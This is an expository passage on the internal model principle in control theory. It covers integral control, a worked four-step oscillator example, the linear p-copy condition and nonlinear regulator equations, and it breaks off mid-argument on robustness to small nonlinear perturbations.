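# What "contains a model" means in the different versions of the internal model principle

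## The regulation problem and one worked example

The internal model principle is a result in control theory, the mathematics of making one system steer another. Informally, a controller that keeps some quantity exactly on target despite a whole class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever generates those disturbances. Francis and Wonham proved this for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), and engineers and biologists have since extended it. The principle is related to Conant and Ashby's older slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

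Control theorists define "model" in different ways, so what the internal model principle implies depends on which definition a theorem uses. Cognitive scientists also speak of internal models, and AI researchers speak of world models. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether these are the same kind of mathematical object.

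A home thermostat setup has all the parts that the internal model principle refers to. The room with its heater is the plant, the system to be regulated. The thermostat's logic is the controller. The gap between the target temperature and the actual one is the regulated error, written e, which the controller has to drive to zero. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists outdoor temperature, sunshine and the occupants' body heat as disturbances to the room. Control theorists treat all the disturbances, and the target if it moves, as generated by one autonomous system, called the exosystem. "Autonomous" means that nothing feeds into it, just as the thermostat has no effect on the weather.

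Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes the exosystem as the "outside world", but Baltieri and colleagues note that he had earlier called it a "convenient fiction". The exosystem defines a class of disturbances. Fixing its rule and letting its starting state vary gives a family of signals, such as all constants, or all sinusoids of one frequency with any amplitude and phase. In *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021) say that a controller solves the regulation problem if, for every signal in the family, the plant's state stays bounded and e goes to zero.

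Two more conditions come up often. The first is error feedback, which means that the regulated error is the only outside signal that reaches the controller. When the error is zero, the feedback path is still there but carries a zero, so the controller runs on its own. *The internal model principle*, a plain-language guide on the Alignment Forum, remarks that this can sound like the opposite of feedback. The condition is stricter than it looks. Baltieri and colleagues note that a controller that has to hold a noisy system within some margin of the target must keep reacting inside that margin, so it never runs on its own.

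The other condition is robustness. Regulation is robust ("structurally stable" in the older papers) if it survives small changes in the plant's parameters while the controller stays fixed. For example, the heater may age, but the thermostat's program must stay the same.

### The integrator

The simplest disturbance is a constant one. Suppose a room loses heat at a steady rate v, and a command u to the heater produces a correction g·u, where the plant gain g is the effect of one unit of command. If we ignore the time the room takes to warm up and choose suitable units, the error is e = v − g·u.

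An obvious controller makes the command proportional to the error. It can't eliminate the error completely, because some error must remain to sustain the command that counteracts the disturbance. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives an example in which the controller must follow a unit step in the target. Raising the proportional gain from 1 to 2 to 5 reduces the remaining error from 0.5 to 0.33 to 0.17, but at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

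An integrator removes the remainder by adding up the error over time:

u(t+1) = u(t) + e(t)

Putting this into the formula for the error gives e(t+1) = v − g·u(t) − g·e(t) = (1 − g)·e(t). If g = 1, the error is gone after one step. For any other g between 0 and 2, the factor 1 − g has absolute value less than 1, so the error shrinks to zero and the command settles at v/g. The designer does not need to know v, and needs to know only that g lies between 0 and 2.

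Åström and Murray also give a more general argument. Suppose the command and the error both settle to fixed values. If the error were not zero, it would keep adding to the running total and the command would keep growing, contradicting the assumption that it settled. So the error is zero. The argument does not need a linear plant, but it does need a steady state, and too much integral gain can prevent the loop from reaching one. Boyd shows in *Integral action* that the steady-state error of a linear loop stays zero even after large changes in the plant's steady-state gain, as long as the loop stays stable.

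On the usual reading, the model is the integrator's rule when e is zero, u(t+1) = u(t), which is also the rule of an exosystem that generates constants. The integrator can hold any constant when e is zero, and a nonzero error moves it toward the right one. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls integral control the clearest success story of regulation theory. It is also extremely common. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong that Åström and Murray cite, about 98% of the controllers contained an integrator. If an integrator contains a model of the outside world, the model consists only of the fact that a number stays constant.

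### One principle, many theorems

Francis and Wonham's theorem extends this from constants to the signals of any linear exosystem. They showed that robust regulation requires feedback of the regulated error and a suitably duplicated model of the exosystem's dynamics inside the loop. Roughly, this is because the controller must be able to keep producing the right correction after the error has vanished, whatever plant it is controlling. Wonham later split the principle into two assertions. The first is that error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model. The second is that robust perfect regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model.

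Good regulation alone doesn't imply that a system contains a model of the disturbance, so every version of the principle needs an extra condition. Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that a system whose output is zero for every possible input regulates perfectly, yet nothing in it could generate the disturbance. Theorists add different conditions and draw different conclusions from them. Sontag therefore describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions and its own meaning for phrases like "class of external signals" and "reproducing all functions". Bin, Sontag and colleagues repeat the point in their survey.

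Several of these theorems define a model through a map between systems. A system, for this purpose, is a set of states with an update rule that takes each state to the next one. A homomorphism is a map from the states of one system to the states of another that gives the same result whether one updates first or maps first:

```
    x  ---- update ---->  x'
    |                     |
   map                   map
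    |                     |
    v                     v
    m  ---- update ---->  m'
```

Both routes from x to m' must agree for every x. Take a 24-hour clock that advances one hour at a time, and map each hour to its position on a 12-hour dial. This map is a homomorphism. For example, 15:00 maps to 3 and 16:00 maps to 4, and the dial by itself also moves from 3 to 4 in an hour. The map merges 3:00 with 15:00, so the dial is a coarser version of the clock. Mapping each hour to "morning" or "afternoon" is not a homomorphism, because you can't tell from "morning" alone whether the next hour is still morning.

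An isomorphism is a homomorphism that matches states one to one, so that the two systems differ only in their labels. A 24-hour clock in London and one in Tokyo are isomorphic, and the map between them adds a fixed number of hours.

The last definition is of a forward-closed set, a set of states that the update rule never leads out of. If the system's state is in the set now, it will be in the set at every later step (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*). For the integrator, the states in which the command u equals v/g form such a set, because the error is then zero and the command does not change.

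### A disturbance that repeats every four steps

A constant disturbance is too simple to show how the definitions of a model differ. One that changes over time shows this better, and the smallest convenient example repeats every four steps.

Let the exosystem's state be a point in the plane, w = (w₁, w₂), with the rule

w(t+1) = J w(t), where J(a, b) = (−b, a).

J turns the plane by 90 degrees. From (1, 0) the state w goes to (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), and back to (1, 0). The disturbance v is the first coordinate of w, so it runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and repeats. Other starting points give other amplitudes and phases, but two quarter turns always reverse a vector, so every disturbance in the class satisfies v(t+2) = −v(t).

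The controller has a state of the same shape, ŵ = (ŵ₁, ŵ₂), and sends ŵ₁ to the plant as its command:

ŵ(t+1) = J ŵ(t) + (0, 1)·e(t)

e(t) = v(t) − g·ŵ₁(t)

The plant is again a bare gain g, nominally 1. This is error feedback, because the controller's only input is e. When e is zero, the controller rotates its state by 90 degrees at each step.

To see what the error does, write the controller's rule one coordinate at a time: ŵ₁(t+1) = −ŵ₂(t) and ŵ₂(t+1) = ŵ₁(t) + e(t). Together these give the command two steps ahead,

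ŵ₁(t+2) = −ŵ₁(t) − e(t),

and so the error two steps ahead,

e(t+2) = v(t+2) + g·ŵ₁(t) + g·e(t).

But g·ŵ₁(t) is v(t) − e(t), by the definition of the error. Substituting that and collecting terms,

e(t+2) + (1 − g)·e(t) = v(t+2) + v(t).

The right-hand side is zero for every disturbance in the class, which leaves e(t+2) = (g − 1)·e(t). If g = 1, the error is zero from the second step onward, whatever the initial states of the exosystem and the controller. For any other g between 0 and 2, the magnitude of the error is multiplied by |g − 1| every two steps, so the error converges to zero.

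In the long run, the controller's state also settles to ŵ = w/g. Zero error means ŵ₁ = w₁/g. The second coordinates satisfy ŵ₂(t) = −ŵ₁(t+1) and w₂(t) = −w₁(t+1), so ŵ₂ = w₂/g.

Here are two runs, both starting from w = (1, 0) and ŵ = (0, 0), one with the nominal plant and one with a plant at half strength.

| t | w | v | ŵ, g = 1 | e, g = 1 | ŵ, g = 0.5 | e, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
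| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0 | (0, −1) | 0 | (0, −1.5) | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1.75) | 0 |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1.75, 0) | −0.125 |

With g = 1, the single error at the start is enough to synchronize the controller with the exosystem, so ŵ equals w from then on. With g = 0.5, the oscillations of ŵ grow toward 2w, the value required when each command has only half its nominal effect. In both cases, the joint states with ŵ = w/g form a forward-closed set on which the error is zero. The first run enters this set after one step, while the second converges to it without reaching it.

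The equation for the error holds for any v, so it also covers disturbances from outside the class. If v is a constant 1, the right-hand side is 2 instead of 0, and at g = 1 the error settles at 2, twice what it would be with no controller. The integrator, in turn, does badly with the four-step disturbance. At g = 1, once it is running, its error repeats −1, −1, 1, 1, whereas with no controller the error would be zero half the time. Whatever the model in each controller is, it is specific to one kind of disturbance.

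### Measuring the disturbance instead

There is a more direct way to cancel v: put a sensor on it and subtract what the sensor reads. Engineers call this feedforward. The compensator sends the command u = v, and the error is

e = v − g·v = (1 − g)·v.

At g = 1 the feedforward compensator beats the feedback controller, because its error is zero from the first step for every disturbance, periodic or not. At g = 0.5 the error is 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0, repeating forever. *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty* (Faanes and Skogestad, 2003) gives the general rule that with an ideal feedforward controller, one that inverts the nominal model of the plant, the fraction of the error left over equals the relative error of that model. Here the fraction is 1 − g. Apart from its sign, this is the same factor that appeared in the feedback loop, where it multiplies the error again every two steps.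 The feedforward compensator applies it only once, so the remaining error persists.

One could recalibrate the compensator to send v/g, but that takes exact knowledge of g, and the next change in the plant would make the calibration wrong again. MIT's *Integral Feedback* (2025), a set of course notes, describes the same problem with the gain that converts a target value into a command. The designer computes that gain from a model of the plant, so an error in the model easily becomes a persistent error in the output. Adding a state that integrates the error makes the gain unnecessary, provided the loop is stable. According to Åström and Murray, early industrial controllers had a constant correction term, the "reset value", which operators adjusted by hand until the error went away. One of the early inventions of integral control automated this adjustment and was called "automatic reset".

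The compensator has no memory and no J, yet at g = 1 it regulates perfectly. So perfect regulation of one plant does not by itself imply an internal model, and a theorem has to add a further condition. Wonham's two assertions add error feedback or robustness, and the compensator lacks both. Sontag, who assumes neither robustness nor a division into plant and controller, instead requires the output to reflect sudden changes in the input. At g = 1 the compensator fails that condition too, because its error stays at zero however v changes.

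The feedback controller clearly has something that the compensator does not, but it is hard to say what in the controller counts as the model. One candidate is the rule J, which would still be in the controller if someone disconnected the plant. Another is the moving state ŵ, although ŵ equals w only when g = 1. A third is the match between ŵ and w, given by ŵ = w/g, which holds only once regulation has succeeded and depends on the plant as well as the exosystem.

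## Linear systems: copies of the disturbance's persistent modes

For linear systems, control theorists chose the rule J as the model. In the tradition of Francis and Wonham and of Davison's *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems* (1976), whether a controller contains a model depends only on its update rule, not on its current state or that state's match with the exosystem.

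The definition uses modes, which are patterns of motion that the update rule only multiplies by a number λ, called the eigenvalue. After t steps, the pattern is multiplied by λ^t. An eigenvalue of 1 gives a constant, and 0.5 gives a motion that halves at every step. J has eigenvalues i and −i, which together describe one real oscillation with a period of four steps. A mode decays if |λ| < 1 and persists otherwise. In continuous time, the mode is e^(λt), which decays if the real part of λ is negative.

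### The p-copy condition

Suppose there are p regulated errors, collected in a vector e, and write the controller as

z(t+1) = F z(t) + B e(t)

u(t) = K z(t).

The matrix F is the controller's rule when all the errors are zero. In the four-step example F is J and p is 1.

The exact condition uses the minimal polynomial of a matrix, which encodes the shortest recurrence that every motion of the system satisfies. Constants satisfy v(t+1) − v(t) = 0, which gives the polynomial x − 1. The four-step exosystem satisfies v(t+2) + v(t) = 0, which gives x² + 1. A ramp, which grows by the same amount at each step, satisfies v(t+2) − 2v(t+1) + v(t) = 0, which gives (x − 1)².

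The other notion is invariant factors. A change of coordinates can split any square matrix into blocks that each run a single recurrence, with each block's characteristic polynomial dividing the next block's. These polynomials are the matrix's invariant factors, and the last is its minimal polynomial. For example, two separate four-step oscillators have the invariant factors x² + 1 and x² + 1.

Let α be the exosystem's minimal polynomial without the factors that belong to decaying modes. The controller satisfies the p-copy condition if α divides at least p of the invariant factors of F. F then contains the exosystem's persistent dynamics at least once for each regulated error.

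Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, give an equivalent form in terms of Jordan blocks, which are chains of states that share an eigenvalue and feed one into the next. For each block in the exosystem, the controller needs at least p blocks of that size or larger with the same eigenvalue. For example, a controller needs two integrators in series, which form one block of size two, to cancel a ramp in one error, whereas it needs two integrators side by side, which form two blocks of size one, to cancel constants in two errors.

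Decaying modes are exempt because their effect on the error dies out in any stable loop. Suppose the disturbance in the four-step example is v(t) = 0.5^t. At g = 1 the error equation gives e(t+2) = v(t+2) + v(t) = 1.25 · 0.5^t, which goes to zero even though the controller has no mode that halves at each step. If all of the exosystem's modes decay, α is 1, which divides everything, so the controller needs no model. The condition therefore covers only the modes that would otherwise remain in the error forever, even though decaying modes are also predictable.

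By the theorem, a controller that stabilizes the loop achieves robust regulation if and only if it satisfies the p-copy condition. The theorem has to require stability because a controller could otherwise satisfy the condition with p oscillators that are connected to nothing. Those oscillators would never settle, so the loop would not be stable.

Davison showed that such a controller has two parts, a servocompensator and a stabilizing compensator. The servocompensator generalizes the integrator. It takes the errors as its input and consists of identical subsystems, one per regulated error, whose dynamics depend on the disturbances and reference signals. The stabilizing compensator only makes the whole loop stable. According to Davison, a robust controller of this kind exists for "almost all" linear plants that have at least as many independent commands as regulated errors and whose regulated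 outputs are among the measured ones. If either condition fails, no robust controller exists.

### Why a robust controller needs the copies

The necessity proof is short if it follows a single persistent mode λ. Suppose the exosystem moves only in this mode, so that the disturbance contributes d·λ^t to the errors, where d is a fixed vector with p entries. The entries may be complex, to record both amplitude and phase. In a stable loop the transients die out, and the controller's state settles to z·λ^t for some fixed vector z.

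Regulation means that the error is now zero, and under error feedback nothing else reaches the controller. Its rule therefore reduces to

F z = λ z.

So z is either zero or an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ.

The plant supplies the other equation. At this mode, it multiplies the commands by a matrix of gains, P(λ). For the error to vanish, the plant's response must cancel the disturbance:

P(λ) K z = d.

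If d is not zero, z cannot be zero either, so λ is an eigenvalue of F. The controller must therefore contain one copy of the mode, even without assuming robustness. *Reduced Order Internal Models in Robust Output Regulation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2013) proves this as a lemma before proving the full result.

Next, change the plant slightly, so that P(λ) becomes some other matrix P̃, and leave F and K alone. If the controller still regulates, the same reasoning gives a new vector z̃, again an eigenvector of F, with P̃ K z̃ = d. When there are as many commands as errors and P̃ is invertible, this means

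K z̃ = P̃⁻¹ d.

The right-hand side is the correction the changed plant needs. As P̃ runs over all small changes, these corrections point in p independent directions. But K is a fixed linear map, so it cannot produce p independent vectors from fewer than p independent ones. So F must have p independent eigenvectors for λ, or p copies of the mode. For repeated modes, such as those that produce a ramp, the same argument works along each chain of states.

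A linear plant has four matrices, which describe its internal dynamics, how commands enter it, how outputs leave it, and any direct path from command to output. Paunonen and Pohjolainen's 2013 paper shows that robustness to arbitrarily small rank-one changes in any one of the four is enough to require all p copies. A rank-one change alters the matrix's output in only one direction. Earlier proofs also varied how the exosystem's signals enter the errors. The stronger result matters because an engineer often knows the reference signal exactly and is unsure only about the plant.

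The converse also follows from these equations. Suppose F has p independent eigenvectors for λ. If the map from z to P̃Kz sent a nonzero combination of them to zero, the controller could move along that combination forever with no error and no disturbance, and the loop would not be stable. The map is therefore one-to-one on the span of these eigenvectors, and its values there cover all p dimensions of d. So for any effect the disturbance has on the errors, some motion of the controller cancels it exactly. A stable loop has only one steady response to a given disturbance, so it settles into this one.

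### Dropping error feedback or robustness

The equation F z = λ z depends on error feedback. The argument does not apply to the feedforward compensator, which has no F and receives the disturbance even when the error is zero.

Without robustness, the argument establishes only one copy, which need not be in the controller. Take a motor whose position x is the running total of its commands, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and suppose the position should reach a constant target. The memoryless controller u = 0.5·e halves the error at every step. It needs no integrator because the motor is one. In the proof, the correction needed in steady state is zero, so z can be zero too. Paunonen and Pohjolainen's lemma excludes this case by assuming that the plant does not share the exosystem's modes. Requiring robustness also excludes it, because if the motor's position leaks slightly, with x(t+1) = 0.99·x(t) +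 u(t), the error settles at about 2% of the target.

González and Antsaklis (1989), in *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking*, describe the internal model as a property of the controller in the robust problem, and of the controller and plant connected in series in the non-robust problem. They also show that the map from the regulated variables to the plant's output contains an internal model even when the controller measures something other than the regulated variables. They take this to confirm the intuition that a model is always there, but note that the map need not appear explicitly anywhere in the system. A model that exists only as a mathematical relation between two signals is much weaker evidence about what a controller contains than p copies of a mode in F.

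### Two regulated errors

In the original four-step example, α is x² + 1 and F = J has the single invariant factor x² + 1, so F has one copy for the one error and satisfies the condition. The integrator has F = 1 and the invariant factor x − 1, so it contains a model of constants but not of the four-step disturbance. With only one error, robustness does not increase the number of copies, because error feedback already requires one.

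For a second error, let the same disturbance v act on two channels:

e₁ = v − g₁·u₁

e₂ = v − g₂·u₂

Both gains are nominally 1, so the two channels nominally need the same correction. If e₁ drives a single oscillator as before and the oscillator's output ŵ₁ goes to both channels, ŵ₁ settles to v/g₁. This leaves e₁ = 0 and e₂ = (1 − g₂/g₁)·v.

| Gains (g₁, g₂) | Required commands (u₁, u₂) | Long-run errors, one oscillator | Long-run errors, two oscillators |
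|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (v, v) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2v, 2v) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0.5) | (v, 2v) | (0, 0.5v) | (0, 0) |

The single oscillator still works when both gains fall together, because it can double its amplitude. It fails when only one gain falls, because the plant then needs a different ratio between the oscillator's two outputs, and K fixes that ratio. Rewiring the oscillator would not help, since it could still change only its overall amplitude and phase. With two oscillators, each driven by its own error, the two amplitudes can adjust separately, and both errors vanish for any gains between 0 and 2.

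The second controller has four states, but a controller with four states can still contain only one copy. If one oscillator fed into the other, the four states would form a single block with the invariant factor (x² + 1)². This block counts as only one copy, even though (x² + 1)² contains x² + 1 as a factor. This rewired controller would handle a four-step oscillation whose amplitude grows steadily, but it would still fail in the last row of the table.

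So the robust controller contains two oscillators although the exosystem has only one. The second is needed because the designer does not know the ratio of the gains. One oscillator would be enough to represent the outside world, since the same v acts on both channels. Francis and Wonham's phrase "suitably reduplicated" refers to this duplication, which is the part of the theorem that fits the word "model" least well.

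The number of copies also depends on which plants the designer wants to allow for. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2013) consider three independent shock absorbers and a controller with one oscillator, driven only by the first error. As long as the loop stays stable, one copy is enough if the three absorbers' responses at the relevant frequency always change together. If the first can change separately from the other two, the controller needs two copies. If all three can change separately, it needs three, which would also let it tolerate new connections between the absorbers. For constant targets, one integrator is enough even if the damping of each absorber changes separately, because damping doesn't affect where an absorber comes to rest.

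Laakkonen and Paunonen (2016), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain*, turn this into a formula. When the plant has equally many commands and errors and its gain matrices are invertible at the frequency in question, the smallest possible number of copies of that frequency is

σ = dim span { P̃⁻¹ a : P̃ an allowed plant },

where a is the component of the reference signal at that frequency. This is simply the number of independent corrections that the allowed plants could require. They show that a controller with exactly σ copies can do the job, and illustrate it with a laboratory process of five water tanks whose valve positions are unknown. In the table above, the corrections (1/g₁, 1/g₂) span one dimension if the gains are always equal, and two if they are not.

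### What the copies contain

The p-copy model describes a class of signals, since J fixes the period at four steps but leaves the amplitude and phase open. A controller can contain the full model even when its state is (0, 0) and it has never received an error. Information about the actual disturbance's amplitude and phase enters the state only through errors.

Nothing in J describes the plant. The designer needs some knowledge of the plant to choose K and B so that the loop is stable, but in the one-error example it is enough to know that g lies between 0 and 2. Engineers often do put a plant model into a regulator. *The linear regulator problem for passive systems with strong stability* (2026) explains that a common method is to add a controller based on an observer, a subsystem that estimates the state of the system it is connected to. In some cases, though, the right parameters for the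 internal model stabilize the loop by themselves. A plant model is therefore one way to achieve stability, but the internal model principle does not require it. Davison makes a related point when he describes the servocompensator as "quite distinct from an observer".

The regulator tolerates an error of almost 100% in the plant's gain g, but it must be designed for the disturbance's exact period. Bin and colleagues note that the classical regulators cannot deal with uncertainty in the exosystem. Suppose the disturbance repeats every five steps instead of every four, as v(t) = cos(2πt/5). Then v(t+2) + v(t) equals 2cos(72°)·v(t+1) instead of zero, and at g = 1 the error oscillates forever with about 62% of the disturbance's amplitude.

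The model is also fixed only up to a change of coordinates. The four-step controller's command satisfies u(t+2) = −u(t) − e(t). An engineer could implement this recurrence by storing two successive commands, without referring to rotations or points in a plane. The stored numbers would differ from ŵ, but F would have the same invariant factors, and the controller would send the same commands from corresponding starting states. Sontag shows that for linear systems, under suitable conditions, the exosystem's matrix always appears as a block inside the internal model after some change of variables, though someone who inspected the controller in its original variables might not recognize it.

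The designer also has some freedom in how the model responds to errors. *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (2023) gives an explicit recipe in continuous time. The reference signals determine a polynomial α, and the designer picks a second polynomial β of the same degree, also with leading coefficient 1, whose roots all have negative real parts. The designer then builds a subsystem with the transfer function β/α and places one copy per output on the diagonal of the model's transfer matrix.

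### The same condition in other linear settings

A transfer function describes a linear system by its response at each frequency. Its poles, the points where the response becomes infinite, correspond to the system's modes. The controller must include the poles of the external signals. The loop turns those poles into zeros on the path from the disturbance to the error, and a zero blocks the signal at that frequency. For example, the right-hand side of the four-step error equation, v(t+2) + v(t), is the polynomial x² + 1 applied to the disturbance, and it vanishes exactly for the signals that J generates.

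Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, restates the principle for very general classes of transfer functions. The classical version, due to Vidyasagar, writes the controller as a matrix fraction N·D⁻¹ with stable N and D, and requires the largest invariant factor of the signal generator's denominator to divide every entry of D. Laakkonen's version does not need such fractions, which do not always exist for infinite-dimensional systems. As in the state-space version, only the non-decaying poles count. His necessity proof uses only reference signals, and he warns that the condition may be too strong when there are disturbances but no references. The later *A fractional representation approach to the robust regulation problem for MIMO systems* (2020) includes a signal generator with a time delay, which has infinitely many persistent poles, one at each multiple of a base frequency,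 and a robust controller has to contain all of them.

The principle also holds for plants with infinitely many states. In their 2014 paper, Paunonen and Pohjolainen consider a rod with a heater at each end and thermometers at two interior points. The two target temperatures are constants in the ratio 1 to 3, so the exosystem needs only one constant state variable. Their robust controller has two integrators, one for each thermometer, as the p-copy condition requires, but it does not need to reproduce the flow of heat in the rod.

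If the regulated output is itself infinite-dimensional, such as the temperature at every point of the rod, "p copies" no longer means anything. Paunonen and Pohjolainen use another definition for this case, called the G-conditions. Suppose an error y·λ^t persisted. The controller's state could settle to z·λ^t only if

(λ − F) z = B y.

The G-conditions require that this equation have no solution unless y = 0, and add a requirement for repeated modes. This generalizes Åström and Murray's argument that an integrator cannot come to rest while it is still adding up an error. The definition does not mention copies, but Paunonen and Pohjolainen prove that, for stable loops and under mild technical assumptions, the G-conditions and the p-copy condition are each equivalent to robust regulation, so the two definitions describe the same controllers when p is finite.

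This agreement is good evidence that the linear notion does not depend on a particular choice of matrices or formalism. All these versions still rely on a linear plant responding to a mode with the same mode, so the correction has the same modes as the disturbance. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) formulates the principle in terms of the correction. For every allowed value of the plant's uncertain parameters, the controller must be able to reproduce the input that keeps the error at zero. A controller designed only for the nominal plant normally cannot do this.

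## Nonlinear and biological systems: a generator of the required correction

A nonlinear plant, unlike a linear one, can turn one frequency into several, so the controller may have to produce a signal that the exosystem cannot produce.

A small change to the four-step example is enough to show this. Keep the exosystem, but let the disturbance reach the error slightly bent:

e(t) = v(t) + 0.1·v(t)² − g·u(t)

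When v repeats 1, 0, −1, 0, the command that cancels it at g = 1 repeats 1.1, 0, −0.9, 0, which is v plus 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0. The added part is a constant 0.05 plus an alternation between 0.05 and −0.05. The alternation has twice the frequency of v, so it is a harmonic (a multiple of the base frequency). The exosystem has neither a constant mode nor an alternating one.

The controller from the earlier sections, which contains an exact copy of J, now fails. The right-hand side of its error equation used to be zero and is now 0.2·v(t)², so at g = 1 the error repeats 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 forever. A controller that remembers its last four commands does better:

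u(t+4) = u(t) + e(t)

Since v and v² both repeat every four steps, this gives e(t+4) = (1 − g)·e(t), and the error goes to zero for any g between 0 and 2. The controller's eigenvalues are i, −i, 1 and −1.

Sometimes the controller doesn't need the exosystem's modes at all. If v affects the error only through its square, so that e = v² − g·u, the required command repeats every two steps. The rule u(t+2) = u(t) + e(t) then regulates for any g between 0 and 2. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so it contains no copy of J. For nonlinear plants, therefore, a copy of the exosystem is neither sufficient nor always necessary.

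### The regulator equations

Isidori and Byrnes described the required correction in general form in 1990. Write the exosystem as ẇ = s(w), the plant as ẋ = f(w, x, u) and the error as e = h(w, x), where a dot means a rate of change. Suppose that regulation has succeeded and the transients have died out. In the simplest case the plant's state and the command are now functions of the exosystem's state, x(w) and u(w). The survey by Bin and colleagues shows that they must satisfy the regulator equations:

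(∂x/∂w)·s(w) = f(w, x(w), u(w))

0 = h(w, x(w))

The first equation means that a plant that starts in state x(w) and receives u(w) stays in state x(w) as w changes. The second means that the error is zero in that state. If the equations have no solution, no controller can regulate in this way. In the bent example, the plant has no state and the error depends directly on the command, so only one equation remains. Its solution is u(w) = (w₁ + 0.1·w₁²)/g, where 0.1 and g come from the plant.

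Under error feedback the controller now receives only zeros. Write its rule as ẋ_c = f_c(x_c, e) and its command as u = h_c(x_c, e). Its steady state x_c(w) must then satisfy

(∂x_c/∂w)·s(w) = f_c(x_c(w), 0)

u(w) = h_c(x_c(w), 0).

The controller must generate u(w) on its own. This requirement plays the same role as F z = λ z in the linear proof, and neither requires assuming robustness. It also has the same gap, because the controller has nothing to generate when u(w) is zero, as with the motor that was its own integrator.

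*System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods* (Isidori and Marconi, 2008) proves a version that allows part of the plant to keep moving while the error is zero. The required command then depends on the state z of that part as well as on w. For every pair (w, z) that occurs in the steady state, the controller must have a starting state from which, with zero error, it produces the required command for all time. So the controller may have to match some of the plant's own motion, which the linear definition left out.

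### Generators, and where the knowledge sits

Control theorists turned this requirement into a definition of a model. The exosystem, with u(w) as its output, is immersed in another autonomous system

ξ̇ = φ(ξ), u = γ(ξ)

if there is a smooth map τ from exosystem states to states ξ such that

(∂τ/∂w)·s(w) = φ(τ(w)) and u(w) = γ(τ(w)).

The first condition makes τ a homomorphism, and the second makes the two systems produce the same command. The triple (τ, φ, γ) is a steady-state generator. An internal model candidate is a system η̇ = α(η, u) that takes the command as its input and moves like the generator when it receives the right command:

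α(τ(w), γ(τ(w))) = φ(τ(w)).

It is only a candidate because the designer must still find a stabilizer that brings the whole loop to this steady state.

The plant that squares its disturbance has a simple generator in discrete time, where the first condition becomes τ(next w) = φ(τ(w)). Let τ(w) = (w₁², w₂²)/g, let φ swap the two coordinates, and let γ pick out the first. A quarter turn of w swaps the two squares, so both conditions hold. The generator's state is the same for w and −w, which is sufficient because both require the same commands.

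The exosystem itself is always a generator, with u(w) as the readout γ. For the bent disturbance at g = 1, it applies J to its state and sends the command ξ₁ + 0.1·ξ₁². It has two states, half as many as the four-command controller, but it fails when the plant changes. At g = 0.5 the required commands are 2.2, 0, −1.8, 0. No starting state produces them, because the difference between the first and third commands requires ξ₁ = 2 at the start, while their sum requires ξ₁² = 2. The four-command controller can hold any four numbers, so it adapts to the new gain. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2022) call regulators built around one particular required input "fragile", because a generic change in the plant can move that input outside the class that the model covers.

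Isidori and Marconi also describe a construction that works for a broad class of plants and puts almost all the knowledge in γ. The designer takes a stable linear filter driven by the command,

η̇ = M η + N u,

whose state summarizes the past commands. If the filter has at least 2n + 2 states, where n counts the states of the exosystem and of the part of the plant that moves at zero error, then for almost every choice of M and N some continuous γ recovers the required command from the filter's state.

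A discrete-time analogue is a memory that stores the last few commands. It empties if its input stops, so on its own it has no persistent modes. If the readout is "minus the command from two steps ago" and the controller sends this as its next command, the memory and readout generate the four-step wave. With "the command from four steps ago", they generate every signal that repeats every four steps. The same memory serves both exosystems, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the model. By contrast, the linear p-copy condition requires the model to appear in the controller's update rule at zero error.

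The theorem guarantees that γ exists but does not construct it. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (2025) therefore learns this map from data using Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting unknown functions. *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation* (2026) also combines a generic internal model with an input-driven filter, partly to avoid the structural limitations of adaptive methods. A learned γ contains information about the exosystem and the plant jointly.

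Isidori and Marconi interpret the nonlinear internal model as an observer, a copy of the system that generates the required command, with a correction term that drives the copy's state toward the generator's. This is compatible with Davison's remark about his servocompensator, because the nonlinear internal model estimates the generator's state, which need not be the plant's state.

### Why no finite model covers every small bend

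In the four-step example, four stored commands were enough for any bend, because a signal that repeats every four steps consists of only four numbers. A periodic signal in continuous time has no such limit. Squaring a sinusoid doubles its frequency, cubing it adds the third harmonic, and a general nonlinear function can add infinitely many harmonics.

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, prove that this can make robust regulation impossible. Their plant could hardly be simpler:

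ẋ = w₁ + u, e = x,

where w₁ is a sinusoid of known frequency. Now add a small disturbance term q(w) to the plant, where q may be any continuous function with sufficiently small values. The error stays at zero only if the command cancels w₁ + q(w) exactly at every moment.

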